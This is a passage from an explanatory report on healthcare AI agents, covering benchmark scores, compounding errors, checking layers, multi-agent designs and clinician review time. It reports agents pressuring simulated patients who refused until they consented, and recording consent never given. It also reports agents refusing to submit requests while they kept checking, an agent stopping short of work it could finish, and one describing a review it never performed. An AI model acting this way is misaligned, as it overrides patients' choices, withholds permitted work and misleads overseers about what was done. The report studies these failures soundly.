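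Agents did better when the prompt included guidance on how the websites work. The published example includes advice to download every document before leaving the patient record and a warning that going back partway through an insurer's form loses the work. It also marks which tabs the test checks, so part of the gain may come from knowing how the grader works.

Agents also did better when they received a labelled list of the buttons and fields on the page instead of a screenshot. In the team's harness, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate from 14.8 to 51.9 percent for tasks and from 55.4 to 89.7 percent for subtasks. Hospital and insurer software seldom provides such clean labels, so the screenshot results are closer to what a clinic could expect from that harness.

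Agents in the same harness exceed 90 percent when given step-by-step instructions for each task, according to Steel's HealthAdminBench leaderboard, updated in June 2026. The agents can evidently carry out the individual actions, and much of what they lack is knowledge of the workflow. But a clinic that could write such instructions for every case might not need an agent to choose the steps.

Training can supply some of that knowledge. Bedi and colleagues had an agent follow step-by-step instructions on 100 tasks, then trained Qwen 3.5 on the recorded runs. On the other 35 tasks, the trained model completed 14, compared with 6 before training and 9 for Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement over the untrained model was statistically significant, but the lead over Opus 4.6 was not. All the tasks used the same four simulated systems, so the result doesn't show how well the trained model would perform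 on an unfamiliar website.

Newer models have scored higher, with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both listed at 51.9 percent on Steel's leaderboard. These scores come from Anthropic's own version of the test, which added instruction files for each website and used Opus 4.8 as the judge, so they are not directly comparable with the April results. Screen agents have improved since then. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a general test of computer use, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) offered screen agents for authorization requests much like those in HealthAdminBench.

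### Failures cluster in some tasks

HealthAdminBench has about 12.6 subtasks per task. If the GPT-5.4 agent in OpenAI's software passed each subtask independently with a probability of 0.828, it would complete about 9 percent of tasks. It actually completed 27 percent. The gap is wider for the Opus 4.6 agent in Anthropic's software, which completed 36 percent of tasks but would be expected to complete 5 percent if its subtask results were independent. The gaps probably arise because failures cluster in some tasks while other tasks have none.

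Differences in task length explain part of the gap. The model predicts much higher completion rates for short tasks, and these raise the average more than long tasks lower it. If half of the tasks had 5 subtasks and half had 20, the prediction for GPT-5.4's agent would rise to 21 percent, not far below its real score. The prediction for the Opus 4.6 agent would rise only to 15 percent, so the evidence of clustering is stronger for that agent.

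The predictions also depend on how the team averaged the subtask scores. The results by kind of subtask imply overall rates of about 86 percent for GPT-5.4's agent and 82 percent for Opus 4.6's, both higher than the headline figures. With these rates, the predicted task completion rates are 14 and 9 percent, still well below the real scores.

The Opus 4.6 agent passed fewer subtasks than the GPT-5.4 agent but completed 13 more tasks, because its failures were clustered in fewer tasks. Based on the rates for each kind of subtask, it failed about 3.5 subtasks per failed task, compared with 2.5 for the GPT-5.4 agent.

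Several things can cause clustering. Some tasks are harder than others. An agent that stops early fails everything that remains. Bedi and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to stop when it ran into difficulty, while other models continued until they ran out of steps. One mistake can also cause several checks to fail.

Wrong grades can lower task scores too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3 percent of the verdicts were wrong. Most of these errors came from graders that rejected good work, and the rest came from broken tasks. If the same share of HealthAdminBench's failure verdicts were wrong, the true score of GPT-5.4's agent would be about 38 percent instead of 27. Bedi and colleagues found that their judge rarely disagreed with people, but their comparison did not cover the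 coded checks.

### One wrong kidney value

Suppose a hospital doctor asks an agent to start enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, for Mrs. Lind, a 76-year-old who weighs 60 kilograms and has a clot in her leg. The usual dose is 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours. Because the kidneys clear the drug, the same dose is given only once a day if her creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function, is below 30 mL per minute.

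The estimate depends on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Her level was 0.9 mg/dL in March and 1.8 this morning. The agent searches a date range that ends yesterday and misses the new result.

| Step | Agent's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the latest creatinine | 0.9 mg/dL | 1.8 mg/dL |
| Calculate clearance | 50 mL per minute | 25 mL per minute |
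| Apply the dosing rule | Full dose | Reduced dose |
| Create the order | 60 mg every 12 hours | 60 mg every 24 hours |
| Write the note | "Clearance 50, no adjustment needed" | "Clearance 25, dose reduced" |

The agent's only mistake is in the search. It then uses the right formula and the right rule, but orders twice the correct daily dose of a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The note matches the order, so a doctor who compares the two finds no conflict. The next clinician or agent to choose a drug for Mrs. Lind may take the clearance of 50 from the note without checking the laboratory results. A grader that checks each row would record five failures from this one mistake.

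*EHR-MCP* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 with a hospital's record system and found near-perfect accuracy on tasks that needed one tool call. The model made more errors on a harder task, where it often searched the wrong dates or misread long results, and sometimes failed to identify the most recent entry in a patient's antibiotic history.

A wrong search can also leave an agent without data for its next step. In *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), agents often started by searching the wrong type of FHIR resource. For medication questions, they consistently failed to follow the link from a prescription to the entry that describes the drug. Some agents found the right data but returned no answer because they wrote faulty code to process it.

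Grading each stage separately shows where an error began. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) does this for medical calculations by checking the extracted values, the formula and the final number. This distinguishes a missed unit conversion, for example, from faulty arithmetic. For Mrs. Lind, these checks would find the first error in the creatinine value and none in the formula. Liu and colleagues traced a similar chain in the adrenal case from PhysicianBench, where a wrong diagnosis led to a wrong drug.

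### Lost facts, late discoveries and missing files

An agent can also retrieve the right fact and then lose it. In HealthAdminBench, agents typically see only their recent steps, so they have to write down anything they will need later, such as an insurance number. Bedi and colleagues gave them a scratch space for this, but the agents often failed to record key details.

A larger context window isn't enough to keep agents from failing when they handle many tasks in one session. In an experiment with χ-Bench, Chen and colleagues gave agents all 25 tasks of one type in a single session. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 3.8 percent of tasks on average, compared with 20.9 and 24.4 percent when they did the tasks one at a time. GPT-5.5 filled its context window, and its harness compressed the history four to six times in each prior-authorization session. Opus 4.7 never filled its million-token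 window but finished a similar number of cases. In the sessions the team inspected, the agents had a median of 21 cases open at once. They kept starting new cases and saving partial work without finishing earlier ones.

Some requirements only become visible late in a task, as when an agent reaches the insurer's form and learns that it needs a detail from the chart. A person would go back for it, but Bedi and colleagues found that agents rarely did and often used up their remaining steps. Other agents see the relevant information in time but carry on. Handler writes that many agents in the feeding-pump task could read the date on the expired evaluation but did not recognise that they should stop.

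Unfinished work is common in χ-Bench too. Chen and colleagues classified 5,886 failed runs. In 23.3 percent, the agent never took a required final action. In another 15.6 percent, it got stuck, stopped early or refused to act, and nearly half of these runs reached the 30-minute limit. Errors in clinical reasoning were the largest group, at 35.4 percent, while invented facts accounted for only 0.8 percent.

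Some tasks fail simply because a file is missing. Every equipment order in HealthAdminBench requires the agent to move a document from one system to another, but agents often avoided downloads and uploads even when the task required them. In the team's harness, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 49.3 percent of document subtasks and completed none of the 15 equipment orders. In Anthropic's software, the model passed 92.3 percent of document subtasks and completed 11 of the 15 orders.

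### Actions that cannot be undone

A doctor can correct Mrs. Lind's order while it is still a draft, but in χ-Bench, an agent cannot edit or repeat a step after it has submitted a request or passed a case to the next role. If it omits a document from the request and notices only after submitting, it cannot fix the mistake.

An agent can also cause harm by repeating an action. Suppose it sends an order and receives a timeout message, which is the same whether or not the record system saved the order. The agent should resend the order if the system did not save it, but resending creates a duplicate if the system saved the order and only the reply was lost.

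In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) added faults to tasks based on MedAgentBench, including timeouts, outdated results and data from the wrong patient. Each of the nine configurations of small open models they tested failed between 32.2 and 67.8 percent of the runs with faults, on tasks it could complete under normal conditions.

The team then added MedGuard, software that sits between the agent and the record system. It checks that a result belongs to the right patient, looks for missing pages of data, and compares the record before and after an uncertain order. This raised success on the same tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. In 60 runs where the record system had saved the order but the reply was lost, Qwen3-8B created 51 duplicate orders with simple retries and none with MedGuard.

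Instructions on how to recover from faults were less reliable than MedGuard. With the instructions alone, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell slightly, from 53.8 to 51.2 percent, while MedGuard raised it to 71.8 percent. Ministral-3-8B's rate rose from 49.0 to 59.9 percent with the instructions and to 79.4 percent with MedGuard. When every agent was limited to 12 tool calls, including MedGuard's own checks, MedGuard still had a clear advantage with three of the four models. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear gain.

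Completing more tasks did not always make records safer. With MedGuard, the number of runs that left a forbidden change in the record fell from 67 to 5 of 202 for Gemma-3-12B, but rose from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B. MedGuard also failed when a saved order took time to appear in the record. All four models tested this way failed all 60 runs, because there was no way to check whether the system had saved an order that was not yet visible.

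### What a checking step adds

A check after each step can stop an error before it spreads. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.95, and a checker catches 80 percent of its errors. That is close to the 83 percent of invented facts that the filter caught in the refined OpenManus agent. After each warning, the agent tries the step once more. The step now succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if the first attempt is wrong, the checker notices and the second attempt is right:

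0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

Over 20 steps, the checker raises the success rate from 36 to 79 percent. It adds one model call per step, plus an occasional retry, so the task takes about 41 calls instead of 20. The total cost may be more or less than double, depending on how much of the history the checker reads and how much of that comes from the cache.

This calculation assumes that the checker never flags a correct step. Suppose it catches a share *c* of errors and wrongly flags a share *f* of correct steps, and that every warning leads to one new attempt with the same chance of success. The probability of success per step is then:

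*p*[1 + (1 − *p*)(*c* − *f*)]

A checker helps only if it is more likely to flag a wrong step than a correct one, and its value depends on the difference between the two rates. The table applies the differences Ghafouri measured in the paired correct and faulty runs to the 20-step example. The result is only an illustration, because the judges graded whole runs, not single steps.

| Checker | *c* − *f* | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
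|---|---|---|---|
| Judges that see only the final answer | about 0 | 0.950 | 36% |
| Judges that see the full run, on misreported values | 0.45 | 0.971 | 56% |
| Judges that see the full run, on all errors | 0.75 | 0.986 | 75% |
| Best single judge | 0.81 | 0.988 | 79% |
| Six judges combined | 0.85 | 0.990 | 82% |

A specialised medical model does not necessarily make a better judge. MedGemma 27B separated correct from faulty runs less well than Gemma 3 27B, the general model of the same size. It also missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

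### False alarms and shared mistakes

False alarms become a larger share of warnings as agents improve. Ghafouri estimates that 63 percent of the best judge's warnings are correct when 5 percent of runs contain an error. When 1 percent of runs contain an error, 25 percent of the warnings are correct, so three of every four retries would redo good work. Repeating a search is harmless, but repeating an order can create a duplicate.

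Zhan and colleagues found that their own check, MedGuard, made Qwen3.5-9B less successful on a set of tasks that used outside data. Its successes fell from 481 to 297 of 732 in runs with faults, and from 125 to 69 of 138 on tasks without faults. MedGuard replaced detailed error messages with a general warning that verification had failed. The agent then repeated the same invalid requests and never placed the required orders.

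Too much checking can have a similar effect even without a separate checker. Chen and colleagues retested GPT-5.5 after removing parts of χ-Bench's 1,290-document handbook. On prior authorization, the agent did slightly better with neither the section on procedures nor the medical library than with just one of them. With only one, it kept verifying details and refused to submit requests when it was uncertain. The handbook did help on insurers' reviews, where removing the section on procedures lowered the agent's score from 32.0 to 17.3 percent.

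The calculation also assumes that the checker and the second attempt are independent of the first mistake, which is often untrue. If the checker shares half of the agent's errors, success per step falls from 0.988 to 0.969, and the success rate over 20 steps falls from 79 to 53 percent. In Mrs. Lind's case, a checker that reads the same search results would find the creatinine of 0.9 and approve the dose. It would have to run its own search to find the morning's result.

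A checker may also be swayed by the agent's explanation. When Ghafouri's judges saw the agent's reasoning in addition to its actions and the record's responses, the difference between their detection and false-alarm rates on misreported values fell by 0.18. Giving a checker the original data without the agent's reasoning is therefore safer.

Another check is to have the agent rate its own confidence. *Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation* (2025) describes an agent that does this at each step and gives a low score when, for example, it is unclear which database table to use. This could catch a doubtful choice early, but it would help less in Mrs. Lind's case, because nothing in the March result would lower the agent's confidence.

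Adding more judges helps little because they tend to miss the same errors, as the small improvement from six judges suggests. Ordinary code misses different errors. Ghafouri's rule-based checker caught 71 percent of the inserted errors and a majority of judges caught 87 percent, but together they caught 97 percent. This is close to the figure of about 96 percent expected if their misses were independent, so the two methods miss few of the same errors.

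In Mrs. Lind's case, a few lines of code could compare the creatinine result used to calculate the dose with the newest one in her record and stop the order if they differ. But someone has to write that rule before the error happens, and other drugs will need rules for other values.

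## Does dividing the work among several agents help?

Dividing the work among agents helps when it keeps unrelated tasks out of the same context window. There is much less evidence that agents do better by working together on one patient. A clinic can probably get most of the benefit of separating tasks by using one agent and giving it a new context window for each task.

### Up to 80 requests at once

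The result most favourable to using several agents comes from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when many small requests arrive together. The tasks were to find cancer research abstracts in an index of 234,650 records, extract particular fields from a discharge note, or give a drug dose. Each task had one correct answer, and software checked for an exact match.

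The team mixed the tasks in batches of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. In one design, a single agent handled the whole batch with all three tools and up to ten turns per task. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker model with one tool, then merged the answers. The team tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B in both designs.

| | Batch of 5 | Batch of 80 |
|---|---|---|
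| Accuracy, all four models, separate workers | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy, all four models, one agent | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| Tokens, GPT-4.1-mini, separate workers | 3,700 | 60,000 |
| Tokens, GPT-4.1-mini, one agent | 25,000 | 3.9 million |

GPT-4.1-mini did best. Its workers scored at least 91.4 percent at every batch size, while its single agent fell from 96 percent on five tasks to 33.9 percent on 80. On the largest batch, the single agent used 65 times as many tokens as the workers. It used about 144,000 tokens per correct answer, compared with about 820 for the workers.

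The paper gives running times in seconds, but that would mean the workers took more than 36 hours to finish 80 short tasks, so only the ratios are useful. With GPT-4.1-mini, the workers took three times as long as the single agent on a batch of five, but the single agent took 2.7 times as long on a batch of 80.

### Separate contexts or teamwork?

In the study by Klang and colleagues, each worker agent got a short prompt about one task. The workers never discussed a task, checked one another's answers or built on one another's results. The researchers conclude that an orchestrator can turn existing models into reliable teams, but their explanation for the workers' good results, that nothing irrelevant competed for the model's attention, is an argument for separate contexts.

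Separate contexts also explain the token savings. Suppose each of *N* tasks takes *k* turns, a session starts with *s* tokens, and each turn adds *a*. By the formula for a growing history, *N* separate sessions use

*N*[*ks* + *ak*(*k* − 1)/2]

input tokens, while one session for the whole batch uses

*Nks* + *aNk*(*Nk* − 1)/2.

The token total for separate sessions grows in proportion to *N*, while the total for one session grows roughly with *N*². With three turns per task, *s* = 2,000 and *a* = 1,000, one session uses 3 times as many tokens as separate sessions for five tasks and about 40 times as many for 80 tasks. The measured ratio for GPT-4.1-mini rose in a similar way, from about 7 to 65. Caching would make the gap in dollars smaller than the gap in tokens.

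The experiment does not test a single agent that has all three tools and starts afresh for each task. A few lines of ordinary code could run this test. If that agent matched the workers, separate contexts would explain the whole gain. If it did worse, the orchestrator's choice of tool or the workers' narrower instructions would be contributing to it.

The decline in the workers' accuracy suggests that the orchestrator may even have done harm. A worker has the same task whether 4 or 79 others are waiting, so batch size shouldn't affect its accuracy, yet accuracy fell by 25 points across the four models. If the models are weighted equally, the three weaker ones averaged about 57 percent on batches of 80. Only the orchestrator handled the whole batch, so it is the most likely source of the extra errors. Klang and colleagues instead attribute the decline to the size of the models. The two explanations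 may be the same if small models are poor orchestrators.

The single agent also had a harder output format, because it had to return the answers to the whole batch in one structured reply. On many large batches, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B stopped early without producing that reply. Some of the collapse may therefore come from unreadable output rather than confusion between tasks. All four models were small or old by the time the paper appeared in March 2026.

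### Twenty-five cases in one session

The χ-Bench long-session experiment, described in the previous section, comes closer to the missing comparison. Chen and colleagues gave an agent either one case or 25 in a session, with the same model, harness and tools and no orchestrator in either condition. The table shows pass@1 (%) by type of work.

| | One case per session | 25 cases in one session |
|---|---|---|
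| GPT-5.5, prior authorization | 29.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5, insurer's review | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5, care management | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prior authorization | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, insurer's review | 17.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, care management | 32.0 | 2.7 |

Starting a fresh session for each case was enough to raise the scores, which supports the simpler interpretation of the Mount Sinai experiment. It doesn't prove that interpretation, because the tasks were different and no version used separate workers.

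The agents clearly did much less work on each case when they had a queue, so crowding was probably not the only problem. Working on one case at a time, GPT-5.5 took 54 steps and Opus 4.7 took 68. In the long sessions, both made about 14 tool calls per case, though a step and a tool call are not quite the same unit. In prior authorization, neither agent submitted any requests, so the few passes there presumably came from cases that should not yet have gone to the insurer.

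### One case at a time: scores and costs

Giving each case a fresh session is not enough to make an agent reliable. In the main χ-Bench test, every case had its own session, but the best agent completed only 28.0 percent of the tasks.

The 75 tasks cover three kinds of work, with 25 tasks each. In prior authorization, the agent works for a clinic and assembles a request to an insurer. In utilization management, it works for the insurer and decides whether a request meets the coverage policy. In care management, it calls a high-risk patient, asks for consent to join a support programme, assesses the patient's needs and writes a care plan. The agent has 87 tools for 20 simulated applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents, which the team developed with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine. One agent plays every role in a task, such as the insurer's nurse and then its physician.

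The benchmark has changed since its release in May 2026, and the figures here come from the revised version. The launch announcement, WBOC's *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows*, lists 21 applications, more than 200 tools and 1,279 documents, with the same top score.

Chen and colleagues ran 30 combinations of harness and model three times on each task. The table shows eight of these combinations. The last column is the cost per attempt divided by pass@1.

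| Harness and model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass^3 (%) | Steps per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0 | 18.7 | 76 | $6.47 | $23 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2 | 12.0 | 82 | $1.30 | $5 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.4 | 10.7 | 68 | $9.91 | $41 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 20.9 | 9.3 | 54 | $1.29 | $6 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GLM-5.1 | 18.7 | 12.0 | 58 | $0.27 | $1.40 |
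| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 4.0 | 41 | $11.48 | $66 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 12.4 | 8.0 | 142 | $0.33 | $2.70 |
| OpenClaw, Grok 4.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 65 | $2.66 | $600 |

Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 20 to 37 percent, so the order of the leading agents is uncertain. Out of 225 attempts, it succeeded in four more than Sonnet 4.6, and each extra success cost about $290. Reliability is a stronger reason to prefer Opus 4.6, which completed 18.7 percent of the tasks in all three attempts, compared with 12.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

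GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, completed two thirds as many tasks as Opus 4.6 at about a sixteenth of the cost per completed task. Opus 4.7 scored seven points lower and cost more per attempt in the OpenClaw harness than in Claude Code.

Even $23 is not much for the work involved, since it would pay for only 25 minutes of a clinician's time at the project's rate of $55 an hour. But a clinic would also have to find out which 28 percent of the cases the agent had completed. People also complete the tasks more directly, in 21 steps on average and 40 at most.

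These scores are for models from the first half of 2026. In June, backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record* reported a new best result for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, but gave no score.

### Cases that should wait

The agents did fairly well when a case was ready to proceed and very badly when something was missing. The table shows average pass@1 across all 30 configurations. The figures for insurers' reviews are weighted averages of the rates that Chen and colleagues give for each starting point.

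| Correct outcome | Tasks | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic submits a complete request | 8 | 37.8 |
| Clinic finds the missing documents | 12 | 1.6 |
| Clinic gathers more evidence from the doctor first | 5 | 2.2 |
| Insurer approves | 9 | 31 |
| Insurer denies | 10 | 17 |
| Insurer holds the case for more information | 5 | 3 |

In one case with missing documents, a doctor wants a whole-body scan for a 67-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer. The insurer requires four kinds of document. The pathology report is in the clinic's files, but nobody has attached it, and the doctor's note does not explain how the scan would change treatment. The agent must attach the report, ask the doctor for an addendum, and resend the request.

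Of the 75 tasks, 17 were not completed by any configuration in any attempt. This can be a sign of a faulty task or an unreasonable checklist, but some of the difficulty is real. The health worker who tried part of the benchmark completed all five prior-authorization tasks, including two with missing documents and one that needed more evidence.

Clinical reasoning and unfinished work caused most failures. Agents misread the policy text in a further 13.2 percent of failed runs and made bad tool calls in 10.7 percent. In one unfinished case, Grok 4.3 saved an empty request form for shoulder surgery, and the software reported that the request was not ready and listed 16 missing fields. The agent had already found every value it needed, but it stopped and recommended next steps instead of filling in the form. In another run, the same model wrote an account of an entire cataract review without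 making any tool calls.

The failure categories are rough. Claude Opus 4.7 summarized many of the failed runs, and a program then sorted the summaries partly by keyword. For example, a summary that mentioned the "wording" of a policy was filed under "misread policy" even if the underlying mistake was medical.

Giving each case its own session cannot fix these failures, since each run already had only one case. Using a separate agent for each role might help with some of them, because a nurse's agent and a physician's agent would each have a shorter job and fewer instructions. Chen and colleagues did not compare that design with a single agent that fills every role.

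### Patients who say no

In care management, some agents got consent by pressing patients until they gave in. Fifteen of the 25 simulated patients begin by refusing. One of them, Arun Desai, has kidney failure and diabetes. He tells the agent that he is doing fine and that every programme adds paperwork. GPT-5.4 kept changing the offer and asking again until he agreed, then recorded his consent. Under the handbook, a clear refusal is final once the caller has briefly clarified the facts.

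Chen and colleagues counted 337 failures of this kind, which is 5.7 percent of all failed runs and 16 percent of those in care management. Care management also accounted for 38 of the 48 failures that the team attributed to hallucination. Hallucination failures included runs in which the agent recorded consent that the patient had never given.

The scoring partly conflicts with the handbook. The handbook requires an agent to accept a clear refusal and close the case, but for these 15 patients, an agent that does so fails. An agent passes only if it gets explicit consent without pressure. One listed failure type is behaving ethically but not enrolling the patient. A low care management score therefore does not always indicate bad conduct, and training an agent to raise the score could teach it to persist when it should stop.

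Some agents did win consent fairly. Claude Opus 4.6 called Ms. Coleman, who has heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and kidney disease. She refused to join the programme at first. The agent explained the programme's limits, promised not to contact her daughter and did not guarantee benefits. She agreed to join and told the agent that she had been taking her blood thinner only every other day because of its cost.

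### Would specialists with shorter manuals do better?

A common reason for dividing work is that a specialist agent needs fewer instructions. A relevant χ-Bench experiment removed parts of the handbook that GPT-5.5 worked with. In insurers' reviews, the agent needed the section on procedures, but removing the medical library made little difference. In care management, it scored close to zero with or without the handbook.

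A specialist agent given only the procedures for insurers' reviews might therefore do as well as one given the whole library. In prior authorization, the agent sometimes kept checking instead of submitting, so a shorter manual would help only if it also included a rule for when to stop checking.

Agents often failed to consult the manual at all. On average, they opened 29 percent of the policies that the correct solution relied on. Configurations that opened more of these policies also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 30 configurations. This may be because reading the policies helps, or because stronger models are better at both finding policies and completing tasks. In care management, where the comparison is clearest, agents opened 82 percent of the relevant policies in successful runs and 63 percent in failed runs.

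Worked examples did little to improve the agents' performance. Chen and colleagues gave three agents either one or three successful cases to read, then tested them on the remaining tasks. Scores stayed the same or fell slightly in five of the six comparisons and rose by one point in the sixth.

### When the insurer has an agent too

The other stress test in χ-Bench splits a case between two agents, one preparing the clinic's request and the other reviewing it for the insurer. Both used GPT-5.5 in Codex, had separate tools and records, and could exchange information only through the simulated software. On the 23 prior-authorization tasks that suited this test, GPT-5.5 completed 30.4 percent when it played only the clinic and none when the second agent was added.

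The fall looks worse than it is because the joint test was harder, requiring every check on both sides to succeed. GPT-5.5 had completed 32.0 percent of the separate review tasks. If success on the two sides were independent, it would complete about 10 percent of the joint cases, or roughly two of the 23. At that rate, zero successes in 23 cases would happen about one time in ten, so the test is too small to show that the agents made each other worse.

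The most common failure in the exchange was that the insurer's side never finished the medical director's decision. The paper's failure counts add up to more than 23, so they do not give a reliable share for each type of failure. Five of the cases required a peer-to-peer call, in which the requesting doctor argues the case with the insurer's doctor. Neither agent asked for a call in those five cases, but two calls took place in other cases.

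Those calls were not hard in themselves. Agents completed more than half of the single-agent review tasks that began with a peer-to-peer call, the highest rate for any starting point, although the paper describes these as the hardest reviews. An agent that starts at the call knows a call is due, while the agents in the joint test had to recognise the need for one and request it.

### Three specialists and one patient

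In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) found that dividing a diagnosis among specialist agents improved the individual steps more than the overall result. They used the records of 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain, each of whom had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis. In the multi-agent systems, one agent chose the tests, a second labelled the laboratory results as high, normal or low, and a third made the diagnosis. The team compared 26 of these systems with 8 models that each did the whole job alone.

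The multi-agent systems gathered information more efficiently than the single agents in 78 percent of pairings and read laboratory results more accurately in 88 percent. They also used less computation in 77 percent, as one would expect if each specialist reads less. But they were more accurate in only 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

The team also built a system that used the best model for each job. GPT-4o chose the tests, GPT-4.1 read the results and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the diagnosis. This system diagnosed 67.7 percent of patients correctly, compared with 77.4 percent for one of the best of the other multi-agent systems. Gemini 2.0 Flash had scored 78 percent when it did all three jobs alone, although on a different half of the patients.

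Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues blame poor information flow between incompatible agents. How they chose the agents may also have contributed. They picked the test-ordering agent because it covered the guidelines with few tests, but this measure had no relationship with diagnostic accuracy across all the systems. An agent that orders few tests may leave the next one with too little evidence. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, but the risk remains for a hospital that buys each part of a system separately based on its own score.

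### Panels, debates and auditors

Several agents can also work on the same question and compare answers. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, October 2026) compared one model call with three such designs. In the panel, three specialist agents answered and a moderator kept only what at least two supported. In the debate, three agents exchanged answers over two rounds. In the hierarchy, three agents answered, three more revised the answers, and another chose the final answer. Every agent in a group used the same model, and none had tools.

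The groups scored higher than the single call in 23 of 36 comparisons, across four models and three tasks. If groups made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a split at least that favourable would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. The highest scores improved only slightly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 87.5 percent with a single call to 89.5 percent with a group on medical exam questions, and from 93.5 to 95.0 percent on questions about discharge notes. Out of 200 questions, that is four more correct answers on the exam and three more on the notes, and the groups used at least four times as many model calls. GPT-5.4-mini gained more on finding unsupported statements in discharge summaries, from 0.415 to 0.497.

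Better answers did not always come with better explanations. An LLM judge checked each explanation claim by claim. The rate of false or unsupported claims clearly fell in four of the 36 comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight.

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made almost no difference, but replacing the last agent in a hierarchy of small Llama models with GPT-5.4-mini reduced the share of claims that a reference contradicted from 14.8 to 4.4 percent. GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2 percent, so the six Llama agents added nothing on this measure. Jang and colleagues also cite experiments in which a single model, allowed as many samples as a debating group, recovered much of the group's advantage.

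Other comparisons favour groups partly because the groups have more tools. In *MedAgentBoard*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 100 analyses of hospital data. In one set of modelling tasks, the OpenManus framework completed 42 percent and left 8 percent without a result, while the model alone completed 8 percent and left half without one. However, OpenManus could run and correct its code, while the model alone had to write its program in a single attempt. One agent with the same tools might have done as well. On exam questions, where tools mattered less, the best single-model method scored 89.9 percent and the best group 85.3 percent.

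*A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning* (2026), a study of mental health screening, reached a more favourable result. It reports that a group with an auditing agent beat a single agent on every measure, and that the auditor contributed most to the reduction in hallucinations. The group also looked up supporting evidence, and the paper credits the improvement to the audit and the evidence together. A fair test would give a single agent the same evidence and let it use as many tokens to check its own answer.

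## How much work does checking an agent leave to clinicians?

Checking an agent's draft takes up some, and sometimes all, of the time the agent saves. In a randomised trial at Duke University's health system, staff who searched patients' charts with an AI tool took 37.6 percent less time to finish their summaries, including checking time. Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients have found less consistent savings. Clinicians also miss many of the errors they are supposed to catch, so a short checking time doesn't mean the check was adequate.

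### What checking involves

When an agent hands over Mrs. Ortega's discharge, her doctor first reads the summary and draft orders, which may take a minute. The doctor then compares them with the chart, which takes longer because she must open the laboratory results and medication list. If she notices the missing blood test, she adds it. If the draft is too poor to repair, she discards it and does the discharge herself.

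Staff also have to train the system's users, investigate reported errors and test the system again when the model changes. The hospital pays for this work, even though it isn't part of the time a doctor spends on each patient.

Omissions take longer to catch than wrong statements when a doctor compares the summary with the chart. If the summary says that Mrs. Ortega lost four kilograms, the doctor can check her recorded weights. But the summary doesn't mention ibuprofen, so it gives the doctor no reason to check Mrs. Ortega's painkillers. To notice the omission, the doctor has to know what a complete summary would contain or read the whole medication list, which the agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

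LLM judges do little better than chance on omissions, but people may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed notes with planted errors and caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the objective errors. In another study they cite, clinicians with the source document open found 50.4 percent of omissions. Omissions may therefore take people extra effort to find, but they may not be the only errors people tend to miss.

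Clinicians who check AI-written notes have many errors to find. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations and had two language models try to refute every suspected error. Of the 565 notes, 31.3 percent contained at least one error that was not refuted. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and excluding the invented identities and dates that a record would have prevented lowers the rate to 24.8 percent.

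The error count depends heavily on the reviewer's standard. One model confirmed 9.3 percent of 1,295 suspected errors when told to refute them wherever that was defensible, and 79.0 percent under a more lenient instruction. The standard may also explain why omissions made up only 23.1 percent of the errors in this audit but most of the errors in earlier ones.

### When does delegation save time?

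Suppose a task takes *m* minutes by hand, reviewing the agent's draft takes *r* minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If a failed draft is useless, the doctor reviews it and then does the whole task. The average time with the agent is *r* + (1 − *p*)*m*, which is less than *m* when

*p* > *r*/*m*.

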